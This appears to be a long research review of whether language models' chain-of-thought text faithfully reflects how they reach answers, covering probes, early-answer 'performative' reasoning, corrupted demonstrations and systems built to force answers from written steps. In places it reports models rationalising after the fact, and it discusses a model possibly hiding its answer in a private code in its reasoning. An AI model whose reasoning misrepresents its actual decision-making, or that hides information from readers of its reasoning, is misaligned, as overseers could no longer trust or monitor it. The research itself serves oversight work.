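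The probe's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUC was at least 0.99 on whether a social action is acceptable and on whether a sentence contains an anachronism, and 0.81 to 0.96 on sports understanding. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning generally raised accuracy most. When the reasoning text was replaced with three dots, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

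A probe can predict the model's answer correctly even if that answer isn't yet settled. A question about a cruel act may produce activity related to cruelty, and the probe could predict "unacceptable" from that alone. Cox and colleagues therefore also added the probe's "yes" or "no" direction to the network's activity. This flipped answers more often than adding unrelated directions at equal strength, which shows that the probe's direction influences the answer. But they added it at every token the model wrote, so the experiment can't show that the state before the first word fixed the answer.

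Probes have another weakness when used partway through a text. Just before a model writes a name, its internal state has to contain whatever it needs to produce that name, so a probe may detect the upcoming name rather than the final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested for the two separately by giving Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model's text first named a wrong candidate, a probe trained to predict the candidate about to be named was right 96.6% of the time. A probe trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, when chance was 18.6%.

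On these puzzles, the probe found no sign of the answer before the reasoning began, although the model went on to solve 98.7% of them. The probe's accuracy was still at chance 16 tokens before the conclusion named the answer, and reached 85.7% one token before. A probe can miss information, but this one detected an artificial answer signal that Han and colleagues planted at the same positions, even at a tenth of full strength. The results fit the idea that the model worked out the answer as it wrote.

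Their result does not hold for every task. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with a different kind of probe, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is fixed

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether current reasoning models also have their answers early, using DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of predicting the final choice from an unfinished chain of thought: using a probe, cutting the text short and forcing an answer, and having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text to check whether it had reached a conclusion.

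On a cleaned-up version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the reader could find a conclusion in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the average difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rise. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a gap remained on the hard questions, though a smaller one.

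In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU answers (41%), the probe's confidence was at least 90% at the start and never dropped below that. One of these answers was to a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. Boppana and colleagues call this kind of text performative.

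They also used the probe to stop the model early. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the exact sentence at which the answer becomes fixed. They worked with gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 on competition math, logic puzzles and science questions. After each sentence i, they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence, pᵢ. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

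i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

For gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence tended to rise in a single jump. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The researchers excluded every case that the model got right without reasoning, so even when a model needs its text to reach the answer, it may write much more afterwards.

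They then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a math competition. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. At 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. The earlier text affects the answer more, but changing half the numbers in the later text still changed 28% of answers, so the model still uses that text.

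*Legibility is Not Interpretability* estimates how likely a partial solution is to end correctly by having the model finish it many times. For Qwen3-1.7B on math problems, 24% of responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, and turning on the long "thinking" mode raised that share to 61%. The paper describes such problems as effectively solved before the response begins, but the evidence doesn't show this, because the model writes new reasoning each time it finishes the solution. It may reliably work out 17 × 24 in writing without knowing the product in advance.

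The same measurements are better evidence that an answer was still open when writing began. A model that had already settled on a particular wrong answer should reach it nearly every time it starts again. Of the responses that ended in a wrong answer, only 1–3% were likely throughout to end in that answer with thinking mode off, and 12.4% with it on.

### Random steps in GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1

A model can have an answer early, and its final answer can still depend on the reasoning it writes next. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence in ordinary models such as GPT-4 and reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. They replaced a model's written steps with random reasoning and, in a separate test, added a false suggestion to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option. In what they call the ideal structure, only the random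 steps lower accuracy.

Each effect is the drop in accuracy divided by the largest drop possible. When GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers, random steps cut its accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0%, an effect of 95%. When it added nine-digit numbers, random steps barely changed its accuracy (99.8% to 99.4%), but the false suggestion lowered it to 82.6%. So GPT-4 needed its written steps to multiply but evidently not to add.

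DeepSeek-R1 writes a long thinking section, then a shorter set of steps, then the answer. Replacing the shorter steps with random ones cut its accuracy from 99.6% to 27.8% on addition and from 99.0% to 65.2% on multiplication. On the harder math problems in MATH500, accuracy fell less, from 96.2% to 85.8%. The thinking section was still in place in these tests, and for addition it had presumably reached the right total, but DeepSeek-R1 often followed the random steps to a wrong one.

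Replacing the thinking section while keeping the steps made almost no difference on any task. The steps may already contain the results of the thinking, so this doesn't mean the thinking was useless.

Fu and colleagues tested five ordinary models and five reasoning models on six tasks. They found the ideal structure in 9 of 30 cases for the ordinary models and 19 of 30 for the reasoning models. The two reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accounted for 10 of the 19. The other three, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, had three each. This fits Korbak and colleagues' account of how rewarding final answers shapes reasoning text.

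The categories are cruder than the measurements behind them because they depend on statistical significance. Random steps lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 8.2 points over 600 questions on ProofWriter, a logic test, and by 4.9 points over 204 questions on FOLIO, another logic test. Only the first drop was statistically significant, so Fu and colleagues class GPT-4's work on ProofWriter as real reasoning and its work on FOLIO as something like memorisation, even though the difference between the two drops is fairly small.

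### Does an early answer make the text unfaithful?

If early answers reliably indicated unfaithful text, cutting the text short should be a good way to detect it. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) compares this test with other methods on five datasets in which each chain of thought is labelled faithful or unfaithful. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of a method's success rates on the two labels, so guessing gives 0.5. For Qwen3, cutting the text short averaged about 0.61, and a language model that read the text averaged about 0.58.

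The paper's own method, VERITAS, tracks the network's activity across its layers and over the text. At each point, it uses a mathematical tool called the Jacobian lens to estimate which words the current state makes the model likely to produce later. It then compares these words with those typical of faithful and unfaithful texts. VERITAS averaged 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1.

In the faithful texts, words related to the question's context stayed prominent throughout, and words related to checking became more common towards the end. In the unfaithful texts, the context words became less prominent early on, and words related to explaining and reporting replaced them. On the algebra questions, the difference was clearest in the last part of the text. This is some evidence that faithfulness depends on what the network does while writing as well as on the information it had at the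 start.

VERITAS had an advantage over cutting the text short because it learned from labelled examples. But it can only be as good as those labels, and it still makes many mistakes. On the biology questions, a version without one of its three sets of features scored only 0.60. Still, the weak result for early answering supports Lanham and colleagues' caution about treating the two as the same.

### Could the later text still check an early guess?

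A model might start with a guess and then use its reasoning to test it. In that case, the guess would be readable from the beginning, but the answer would not yet be settled.

Models sometimes change their answer partway through the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90% after the model had considered each option. At step 38 the model began discussing the difference between the two versions. It then changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it. Scalena and colleagues likewise found that gpt-oss-20b often became confident in one answer to a math problem and later replaced it with another.

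Misleading reasoning text can also override an early answer. On the anachronism questions, Cox and colleagues could predict the models' answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began. But when they replaced the reasoning with text that argued for the wrong option, each of the five models changed more than half of its answers.

A check that confirms the guess leaves the answer unchanged, as empty repetition would, so cutting the text short can't distinguish the two. Scalena and colleagues' boundary has the same limitation. If a late check had overturned the guess, the largest jump in confidence would normally have come after the check, and they would have placed the boundary there. Their finding that later sentences don't change the answer is therefore weak evidence of what those sentences would have done if the answer had been wrong.

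The wording of the reasoning gives further but mixed evidence. Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were about half as common per step when the probe was confident throughout (0.020 against 0.045), which suggests that such phrases are not only a habit of style. But they did not reliably occur close to shifts in the probe's confidence, and Scalena and colleagues found that hedging and rechecking were also frequent after the boundary.

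A better test would give the model a wrong guess at the start and see whether its reasoning corrects it. Cox and colleagues' steering experiment is close to this test. They steered a model towards "yes" on a sports question that it had correctly answered "no", and it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to support the new answer. In other cases, the models stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Reasoning that worked as a check should have caught some of these errors. However, the steering continued while the model wrote, so it could have distorted the check as well as the guess.

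## Did models need valid reasoning in the examples they were shown?

In a chain-of-thought prompt with demonstrations, people write the reasoning steps in the demonstrations, and the model writes the steps for the new question. In 2022 two groups of researchers corrupted the steps in the demonstrations and found that models often did nearly as well as before. The researchers changed only the reasoning that the model read, so their results don't show that the reasoning it writes is unimportant. In the more drastic of the two experiments, the model still wrote sound reasoning in almost every case where its answer was right.

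### Demonstrations whose steps lead nowhere

Wang, Min and colleagues ran that experiment in December 2022. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, they rewrote every demonstration by hand so that its steps no longer led to the answer. They tested text-davinci-002 with eight demonstrations on 800 GSM8K problems, and with four demonstrations on the 125 Bamboogle questions, each of which requires combining two facts.

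In one demonstration, Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42. They ate 35, and the question is how many they have left in total.

- The valid version says that they had 32 + 42 = 74 in total, and that after eating 35 they had 74 − 35 = 39.
- The invalid version says that the sister had 42 − 32 = 10 chocolates more than Leah. After eating 35, since 10 + 35 = 45, they had 45 − 6 = 39.

The first step of the invalid version is true but doesn't help find the total. The second adds the eaten chocolates to the difference between the sisters, and the 6 doesn't appear in the problem. One of the Bamboogle demonstrations asks for the grandchild of King Dambar Shah. The valid version finds his son and then the son's child, while the invalid version finds the kingdom's founder and names the founder's child.

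These demonstrations still look a lot like worked solutions. The arithmetic in all eight math demonstrations is correct, and seven end in the right answer (the other gives 37 golf balls instead of 33). But the steps are not logically connected to the question.

The table shows some of the results. The second column gives the percentage of intermediate results the model found, and the Bamboogle score awards partial credit for answers that partly match.

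| Demonstrations | GSM8K, correct answers | GSM8K, intermediate results | Bamboogle, answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 15.4 | none written | 20.6 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 39.8 | 39.4 |
| Steps out of order | 23.1 | 25.2 | 33.8 |
| Reasoning irrelevant to the question | 11.0 | 9.6 | 23.9 |

With invalid demonstrations, the model kept 81% of the GSM8K score it got with valid ones. That figure slightly overstates how well invalid demonstrations worked, because the model could already solve 15.4% of the problems without any reasoning. Valid demonstrations raised that score by 33.1 percentage points and invalid ones by 24.1, about 73% as much, so validity accounted for roughly a quarter of the benefit.

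Chance also doesn't explain the loss. On 196 of the 800 problems, only one of the two prompts led to the right answer. It was the valid prompt on 134 of these and the invalid prompt on 62. Wang and colleagues take the 62 as further evidence that the validity of the demonstrations has no strong connection to the quality of the output, but the valid prompt succeeded alone more than twice as often.

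### Counting the intermediate results

Wang and colleagues checked both the model's final answers and whether its text contained the intermediate results needed to solve each problem, such as the 74 in the chocolates problem. They did this because scoring only final answers rewards nonsensical reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck and gives no credit to a solution that goes wrong only in its last step. For GSM8K they took the intermediate numbers from the dataset's own solutions, and for Bamboogle they labelled the linking facts by hand.

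A model's output could contain the right number in a sentence that makes no sense. To check for this, the researchers read 20 outputs for each version of the prompt. They found that whenever the model reached a correct intermediate result, the words around it were also correct.

Invalid demonstrations lowered the model's score on this measure less than they lowered its score on final answers. The model found 39.8% of the intermediate results with invalid demonstrations and 43.9% with valid ones, so it kept about 91% of its score. There is no baseline to subtract, because a model prompted without reasoning writes no intermediate results. A sound solution also scores lower on this measure if it takes a different route from the reference.

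Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning the model wrote after invalid demonstrations looked just like what it wrote after valid ones. When its final answer was right, the written steps were almost always valid. They also compared the failed attempts on 20 problems the model solved only with the valid prompt and 20 it solved only with the invalid prompt. Both groups had a similar mix of misread questions, missing steps and calculation errors.

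### What the demonstrations did have to get right

The model scored far lower with irrelevant demonstrations than with invalid ones, and lower even than with no reasoning at all. In one irrelevant demonstration, the question about Leah's chocolates is followed by valid reasoning about a different problem. Patricia has 29 inches of hair and wants to donate 19 inches and keep 31. She needs 19 + 31 = 50 inches, so she must grow 50 − 29 = 21 more.

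Wang and colleagues read 20 of the resulting outputs and found that in 15 of them the model had also written about something other than the question. Recurring topics included cats and dogs, and passengers and buses. This may be partly because the final answers in the demonstrations also belonged to the wrong problem. When the researchers made only the wording irrelevant and kept the original numbers and answers, accuracy was 32.8%.

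Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly learned to reason during its original training. On their account, the demonstrations show it that the output should be steps relevant to the question, in a sensible order. Results from other models fit this. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained on chains of thought for both kinds of task, scored 63.8% on GSM8K with valid demonstrations, 64.4% with invalid ones and 64.5% with irrelevant ones. PaLM without that training fell from 37.0% with valid demonstrations to 31.8% with invalid ones and 16.4% with irrelevant ones.

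### Symbols, patterns and text

Three months earlier, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, had divided demonstrations into symbols (numbers, names and dates), patterns (equations, or a fixed sentence structure) and text (everything else), and tried to change one of these at a time. Their main model was a PaLM with 62 billion parameters. The table gives its percentage accuracy on GSM8K, sports plausibility questions, date calculations and sorting lists of digits.

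| Demonstrations | GSM8K | Sports | Dates | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 10.1 | 71.1 | 31.6 | 46.0 |
| Original reasoning | 27.4 | 93.7 | 45.2 | 60.6 |
| Placeholders for symbols | 25.7 | 92.1 | 37.4 | 61.8 |
| Unusual symbols | 28.2 | 79.7 | 44.5 | 80.0 |
| Wrong patterns | 24.4 | 46.0 | 44.8 | 64.8 |
| No patterns | 21.5 | 79.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 |
| Patterns only | 10.0 | 74.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |
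| People and objects that don't match the question | 16.6 | 69.2 | – | – |
| Unusual word order | 23.2 | 68.3 | 30.8 | – |

When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh replaced the numbers in GSM8K demonstrations with symbols, the model's accuracy fell by less than 2 points. In one demonstration, Shawn starts with α toys and gets β from each parent, which is λ more toys, and α + λ = π. Wang and colleagues pointed out that Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh usually changed the question to match, so the reasoning was still correct. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could do without valid reasoning.

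The test with wrong patterns comes closer. On GSM8K, it used false equations such as 5 + 3 = 7, which lowered the model's score by 3 points. This alters the reasoning less than the change to the chocolates problem did, because the words around the equation still describe a sensible solution.

On the sports questions, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, slightly below chance, when the demonstrations used wrong patterns. The answer depends on whether the player's sport matches the activity's, so a wrong sport breaks the link between the reasons and the answer. The model evidently learned the wrong thing from these demonstrations.

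The effect of changing the wording varied with the change and the task. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh rewrote the reasoning in the style of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character ("With 5 toys, Shawn started"). This lowered the GSM8K score by only 4 points, but it removed the whole benefit of the reasoning on sports and dates, where the pattern is in the sentences themselves. When a question about Shawn's toys came with reasoning about Teddy's cookies, most of the benefit on GSM8K disappeared, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' results on relevance.

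Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh think the model uses patterns to work out how to connect its clauses, and text to bring in meaning and everyday knowledge. In one problem, the model had to count the legs of 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds. After the full demonstrations, it wrote that dogs and cats have 4 legs each and birds have 2, and got 48. After demonstrations with only equations, it wrote 5 + 2 + 10 = 17. After demonstrations without equations, it also answered 17. In another problem, it had to find the weight of a dog 44 times as heavy as a 5-pound one. It wrote out the multiplication and got 220 after the full demonstrations, but answered 216 after demonstrations without equations.

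Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh argued that the steps in a demonstration mainly show the model what the task is, and may do little to teach it how to solve the task. In the later version of the study, *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?*, Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh (2023) wrote more cautiously that accurate demonstrations matter where they are needed to convey the task, and that inaccurate ones hurt on some tasks and help on others.

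### Does the model's own text matter?

A student who already knows how to add might be given the invalid chocolates solution as a worked example, ignore its logic, copy its layout and write a correct solution to the next problem. This would show that the student didn't need a valid example, but the student could still have relied on their own working to reach the answer.

The model text-davinci-002 wrote sound steps before its correct answers, so the experiment left the relation between those steps and the answers almost untested. If the model had copied the invalid reasoning in its examples and still answered correctly, that would have been strong evidence that its answers did not come from the text. Lanham and colleagues later tested this relation by inserting mistakes into a model's own text.

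Some of the results hint that the model's own text affected its answers. When irrelevant demonstrations led the model to write about cats and dogs, it got fewer answers right than it did with no reasoning, even though the prompt still included the question. When its text omitted the legs, its answer did too. As with the failed PrOntoQA proofs, this is only suggestive, since the prompt could have caused the errors in both the text and the answers.

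The experiments bear indirectly on faithfulness. A model that writes orderly, sensible steps even when the examples in its prompt contain invalid reasoning must have a strong tendency to write that way, so sensible-looking reasoning is weak evidence about how it reached a particular answer.

### Harder tasks and unfamiliar procedures

The test had covered only two datasets, GSM8K and Bamboogle, so Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) repeated it in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks that were especially difficult for earlier models. In one invalid demonstration, "not not True" is reduced to "not True" on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives. OpenAI's Codex, the only model the researchers could afford to test, did almost as well on average with invalid demonstrations as with valid ones, and better than with demonstrations without reasoning.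 Its results varied a lot between tasks.

They also found that the published demonstrations for at least three of the tasks already contained mistakes. One replaces −41 with −61 halfway through a calculation and then states that (−61) × (−3) = 123, which is the right answer to the original problem. The prompts had worked despite these mistakes, which nobody had noticed.

The finding does not hold when the model has to learn the procedure from the prompt. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 add numbers in base 9, where columns carry at 9 instead of 10. To add 86 and 57, the model has to work out that 6 + 7 is 13, or one nine and 4 left over, so it writes 4 and carries 1. Then 8 + 5 + 1 is 14, or one nine and 5 left over, so the answer is 154.

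Zhou and colleagues inserted wrong steps between the correct ones, such as adding 8 to the 13 for no reason, and kept the right final answer. GPT-3.5 scored 46.4% with three clean demonstrations and 7.2% with no demonstrations. Its score fell to 23.2% with two wrong steps in each demonstration and to 6.0% with six, which was no better than having no demonstrations.

By contrast, swapping whole solutions between the demonstrations, so that each question was followed by the reasoning for another, lowered accuracy only to 34.5%. This is nearly the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found on GSM8K, where relevance mattered more than validity. The results probably differ because the swapped solutions still show how to add in base 9, which GPT-3.5 needed to learn. On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 could already add and subtract, and the examples mainly had to keep its reasoning relevant to the question.

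Models can also make use of invalid reasoning when it is labeled as wrong. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo demonstrations with a valid explanation followed by one marked as wrong. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.2% to 76.0% when the wrong explanations were of the kind in the chocolates example, and to about 80% when they were disordered or irrelevant. The prompts were also longer, which may account for some of the gain.

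### Newer models and their demonstrations

Many newer models do not need demonstrations for school math. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that models such as the Qwen2.5 series generally did at least as well on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, with only an instruction to reason step by step as they did with demonstrations. Demonstrations had seemed to help on GSM8K because a common scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer. Without demonstrations, the models put their answers in a box, and the program often missed them. Some weaker and older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still solved more problems with demonstrations after the researchers corrected the scoring.

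Replacing half of the words and symbols in the demonstrations with "XXX" usually did the Qwen2.5 models little harm, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations. That conclusion may be too strong. Giving LLaMA3.1-8B eight demonstrations instead of none barely changed its accuracy on GSM8K, but it did change which problems the model solved. The model got 91 problems wrong both with and without demonstrations, another 92 only without them, and another 91 only with them.

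*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that rewording the questions in correct demonstrations, without changing the task, can substantially lower accuracy, especially for smaller models and harder tasks.

The evidence is mixed on whether demonstrations help reasoning models. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) argues that they improve performance and reduce overthinking. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that demonstrations lowered accuracy in tests of Qwen3 models and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The demonstrations were long, high-quality solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to similar problems. On AIME 2025, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%.

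In one case, the demonstration was about a rule that forbids certain neighbouring pairs. The new problem was about choosing chairs from a row so that no three adjacent chairs are all chosen, which allows adjacent pairs. The model still applied a rule against pairs.

The researchers also had the model write its reasoning with a demonstration in view, then removed the demonstration before the model wrote its answer. The model did better than when the demonstration stayed, but worse than with no demonstration. It had the reasoning text whether or not the demonstration was removed, so the demonstration must have influenced some answers directly, as well as through the text.

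## Could a system be built so that its answer had to come from its written steps?

Two DeepMind papers from 2022 split the work between separate calls to a language model, so that the call that draws a conclusion never receives the question. This makes the answer depend largely on the written steps, whereas in the other experiments that year the model was free to ignore its written text. The method doesn't show why the model chose those steps, and it requires problems that include all the relevant facts. More recent work tries to get a similar effect in ordinary chains of thought by hiding the question while the model answers or by changing how the model learns.

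### One call picks facts, another draws a conclusion

In May 2022, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins reported in *Selection-Inference* that language models were fairly good at single inferences but struggled to chain several together. They therefore had a program ask the model for one inference at a time. Saparov and He found much the same strengths and weaknesses with PrOntoQA later that year.

One puzzle in their prompts states that nice people are quiet, that Dave is nice if he is smart, that Dave is smart, and that Harry is cold. Is it true that Dave is not quiet? The system needs two rounds:

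1. The selection call receives all the statements and the question. It picks "If Dave is smart then Dave is nice" and "Dave is smart".
2. The inference call receives only those two sentences. It writes "Dave is nice", and the program adds this to the list of statements.
3. The selection call receives the longer list and the question. It picks "Nice people are quiet" and "Dave is nice".
4. The inference call receives those two sentences and writes "Dave is quiet", so the answer is "False".

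Both calls go to the same model, with five demonstrations and no extra training. In the selection call, the program has the model score every statement on the list, takes the most probable one, and repeats this until the selection is complete, so the model can't add text of its own. When the researchers let the model write its selections freely, it often made up facts.

The inference call can write anything, but nothing in its input shows that the question is whether Dave is quiet. So neither call can go straight from the question to an answer. The second model in the bakery example, which answered 45 whatever its text said, could do that here only if the selected facts alone were enough to make it produce 45.

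### The ten tasks

The researchers tested a model with 7 billion parameters on ten tasks. Five came from bAbI, which has simple puzzles about things like where people have gone, and five came from ProofWriter, which has true-or-false puzzles like the one about Dave. In the conference version (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2023), the model averaged 58.75% with Selection-Inference, 41.32% with chain-of-thought demonstrations and 2.94% when it answered directly. A model 40 times larger reached 44.03% with chain of thought.

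These comparisons make the system look better than it is. The 2.94% score counted only answers that matched the correct answer word for word. When the same model only had to choose from a list of answers, it scored 59.21% without any reasoning. On ProofWriter, direct answers scored 0.34% and chain of thought 15.73%, although guessing "True" or "False" should give about 50%. Both methods were evidently failing to produce answers in the expected form.

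Selection-Inference could not fail in that way. The program returned "True" if one of the system's conclusions matched the statement in question and "False" otherwise, so a run that reached no useful conclusion still had a good chance of being right. The system scored 57.93% on ProofWriter. If these averages cover all five ProofWriter tasks, chain of thought must have averaged about 67% on the five bAbI tasks, compared with about 60% for Selection-Inference. The system answered every question correctly on one bAbI task, which needs a single deduction.

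There is better evidence that it improved the steps themselves. Human raters judged 60% of its selections on bAbI valid, compared with 47% for chain of thought, and 56% of its inferences correct, compared with 38%. The other 44% of its inferences were wrong, so a system can be forced to answer from its written steps and still reason badly.

### A definition taken from logic

Creswell and Shanahan formalized the idea in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (August 2022). They call a system faithful if its computations mirror the textbook definition of logical validity. Let C be the set of statements given in the problem. Each step k consists of a set of selected statements sₖ and an inference iₖ.

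- A trace is connected if every statement in sₖ is either in C or equal to iⱼ for some earlier step j < k.
- A trace is valid if it is connected and each iₖ follows logically from sₖ.

The design guarantees connected traces, apart from rare formatting failures. It guarantees valid traces only if the inference model never makes a logical mistake. Requiring validity is stricter than requiring faithfulness in the usual sense, because an invalid trace can still accurately record where the answer came from.

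The new system used four components, each a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model:

- The selection model writes only labels such as "sent 4", and a program fills in the sentences.
- The inference model writes what follows from the selected sentences.
- The halter decides when to stop. After each round it receives the question and the latest conclusion, and judges whether it can answer. If so, it chooses an answer using only the conclusion and the list of options. If it never reaches that point, the system returns "Unknown".
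- The value function estimates whether the latest step is valid and on the shortest route to the answer. The program generates several possible next steps, keeps the most promising partial traces, and continues from those.

One science question asks what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The system concluded from three stated facts that congestion usually decreases as the number of runways increases. The halter then matched that sentence to the option "increasing the number of runways at the airport".

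On ProofWriter, the halter also needed the question, which contains the statement it has to classify as true or false. Creswell and Shanahan point out that the question alone gives no clue to the answer, because "true" and "false" are equally common.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The baselines are models of the same size that write the whole proof at once.

| System | ProofWriter | Science questions | Science questions with irrelevant facts added |
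|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, then its own answer | 65.4 | 64.6 | 7.8 |
| Whole proof, halter answers | 79.9 | 78.5 | 60.3 |
| Whole proof, halter and search | 85.4 | 82.9 | 76.2 |
| Separate steps, halter answers | 78.3 | 72.4 | 55.9 |
| Separate steps, halter and search | 88.1 | 83.2 | 72.9 |

The search raised accuracy, especially on five-step ProofWriter puzzles, where it took the system from 38.4% to 63.4%. Separating the steps did not raise accuracy by itself, but when the list included irrelevant facts, the system with separate steps made up facts in almost no problems, compared with 40% for the whole-proof model with search.

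The first two rows are the most relevant to whether models use what they write. On ProofWriter, a model that wrote a proof and then its own answer was right 65.4% of the time. When the halter answered from the model's proof instead, accuracy was 79.9%. The two versions were trained separately, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the first model often failed to use its own proof.

### Taking away the facts

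Creswell and Shanahan also tested whether the answers depended on the trace. They removed the facts from ProofWriter puzzles, leaving only the rules, which made a valid proof impossible. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 29.5% for the system with separate steps (without search), but only from 65.4% to 61.2% for the model that wrote a proof and its own answer. They conclude that only their system reliably used its trace.

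This is fairly strong evidence that the whole-proof model used a shortcut, since having the facts made so little difference. The result for the paper's own system is harder to interpret. It answered "Unknown" in 69.7% of cases, correctly in 29.5%, and wrongly in under 1%. So it answered about 30% of puzzles that it had no valid way to solve, and was nearly always right when it did.

The paper notes that the rules can leak the answer. If a rule ends "then the cow is green", the inference model may write that the cow is green without evidence that the rule applies. That step would be invalid, but the answer would still have come from the written steps, and a reader could spot the mistake.

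For the science questions, they swapped in facts from an unrelated problem. Their system then got 9.4% right, and the whole-proof model got 30.0%. The printed examples have four options each, so 30.0% is not much better than guessing, and their system could answer "Unknown" instead of guessing. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether either system used its trace.

### What the trace still hides

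In one puzzle, Selection-Inference had to work out the colour of a rhino called Julius, given two white rhinos, Bernhard and Brian, and a green one, Greg. The system selected Greg as its evidence and concluded that Julius is green. Creswell and colleagues present this as an advantage because the trace shows which evidence the answer rests on, whereas an ordinary model might say "green" without explanation.

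But the trace doesn't explain why the system chose Greg over the two white rhinos, and that choice determined the answer. The selection call's input included the question. If the model was already likely to give a particular answer, it could select facts that lead to it, and the result would look like a neutral deduction. The value function could have the same effect, because it also receives the question when it ranks traces.

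Creswell and Shanahan's training method partly addresses this objection, though they don't discuss it. They trained each component separately on correct steps and never rewarded the system for right final answers. So the selection model had no incentive to signal an answer through its choice of facts, as with process-based feedback. It could still have a bias from its original training.

Each call is also opaque. In one example, the inference model is given the sentences that a toaster contains a heating element and that heating elements turn electricity into heat, and it outputs that a toaster turns electricity into heat. It may have used the two sentences, or it may have learned this in training. Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that they cannot guarantee each step is logical and that unrelated facts may lead to a nonsensical conclusion. They rely on the value function to filter out poor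 steps. Given valid selections, the inference model was right at least 99.9% of the time on ProofWriter, but only 64% of its conclusions on science questions passed an automatic comparison with the reference.

The most practical limitation is that someone has to supply the facts. Creswell and Shanahan acknowledged that the facts are unlikely to be supplied in most real settings, and they hoped later systems would retrieve them themselves.

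### Hiding the question while the model answers

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, applied the principle to ordinary chains of thought, which don't need a list of facts. The model writes its reasoning with the question in view. A program then removes the question, and the model has to answer from the reasoning alone. The training reward is

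R = ln π(answer | text) − ln π′(answer | text′),

where π is the model in training, π′ is the original model, and text′ is the original model's reasoning. The reward is higher when the new text makes the correct answer more probable.

Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered long additions by listing the numbers and stating a wrong total. After training, it added them one at a time. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 19.6% to 57.1%, compared with 63.3% for a version that still had access to the question while answering. Hiding the question lowered accuracy by an average of under 4 points across five tasks, but by 13 points on the MMLU exam questions (55.5% against 68.7%).

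A model could defeat the purpose by using a private code to hide the answer in its text. Viteri and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, partly because the training penalises text that strays too far from the original model's style. They also found that Llama's reasoning helped other models predict the answer, including GPT-2, which is too weak to decode a sophisticated code.

That is good evidence against a private code, but it doesn't show that the answer came from the steps. If the network computes 45 first and then writes a justification ending in "the answer is 45", any model can get the answer from the text, even though the steps are a post-hoc rationalisation. Viteri and colleagues reply that on hard problems the network can't work out the answer while reading the question, so it has to use the text for reasoning, but this reply doesn't cover easy problems.

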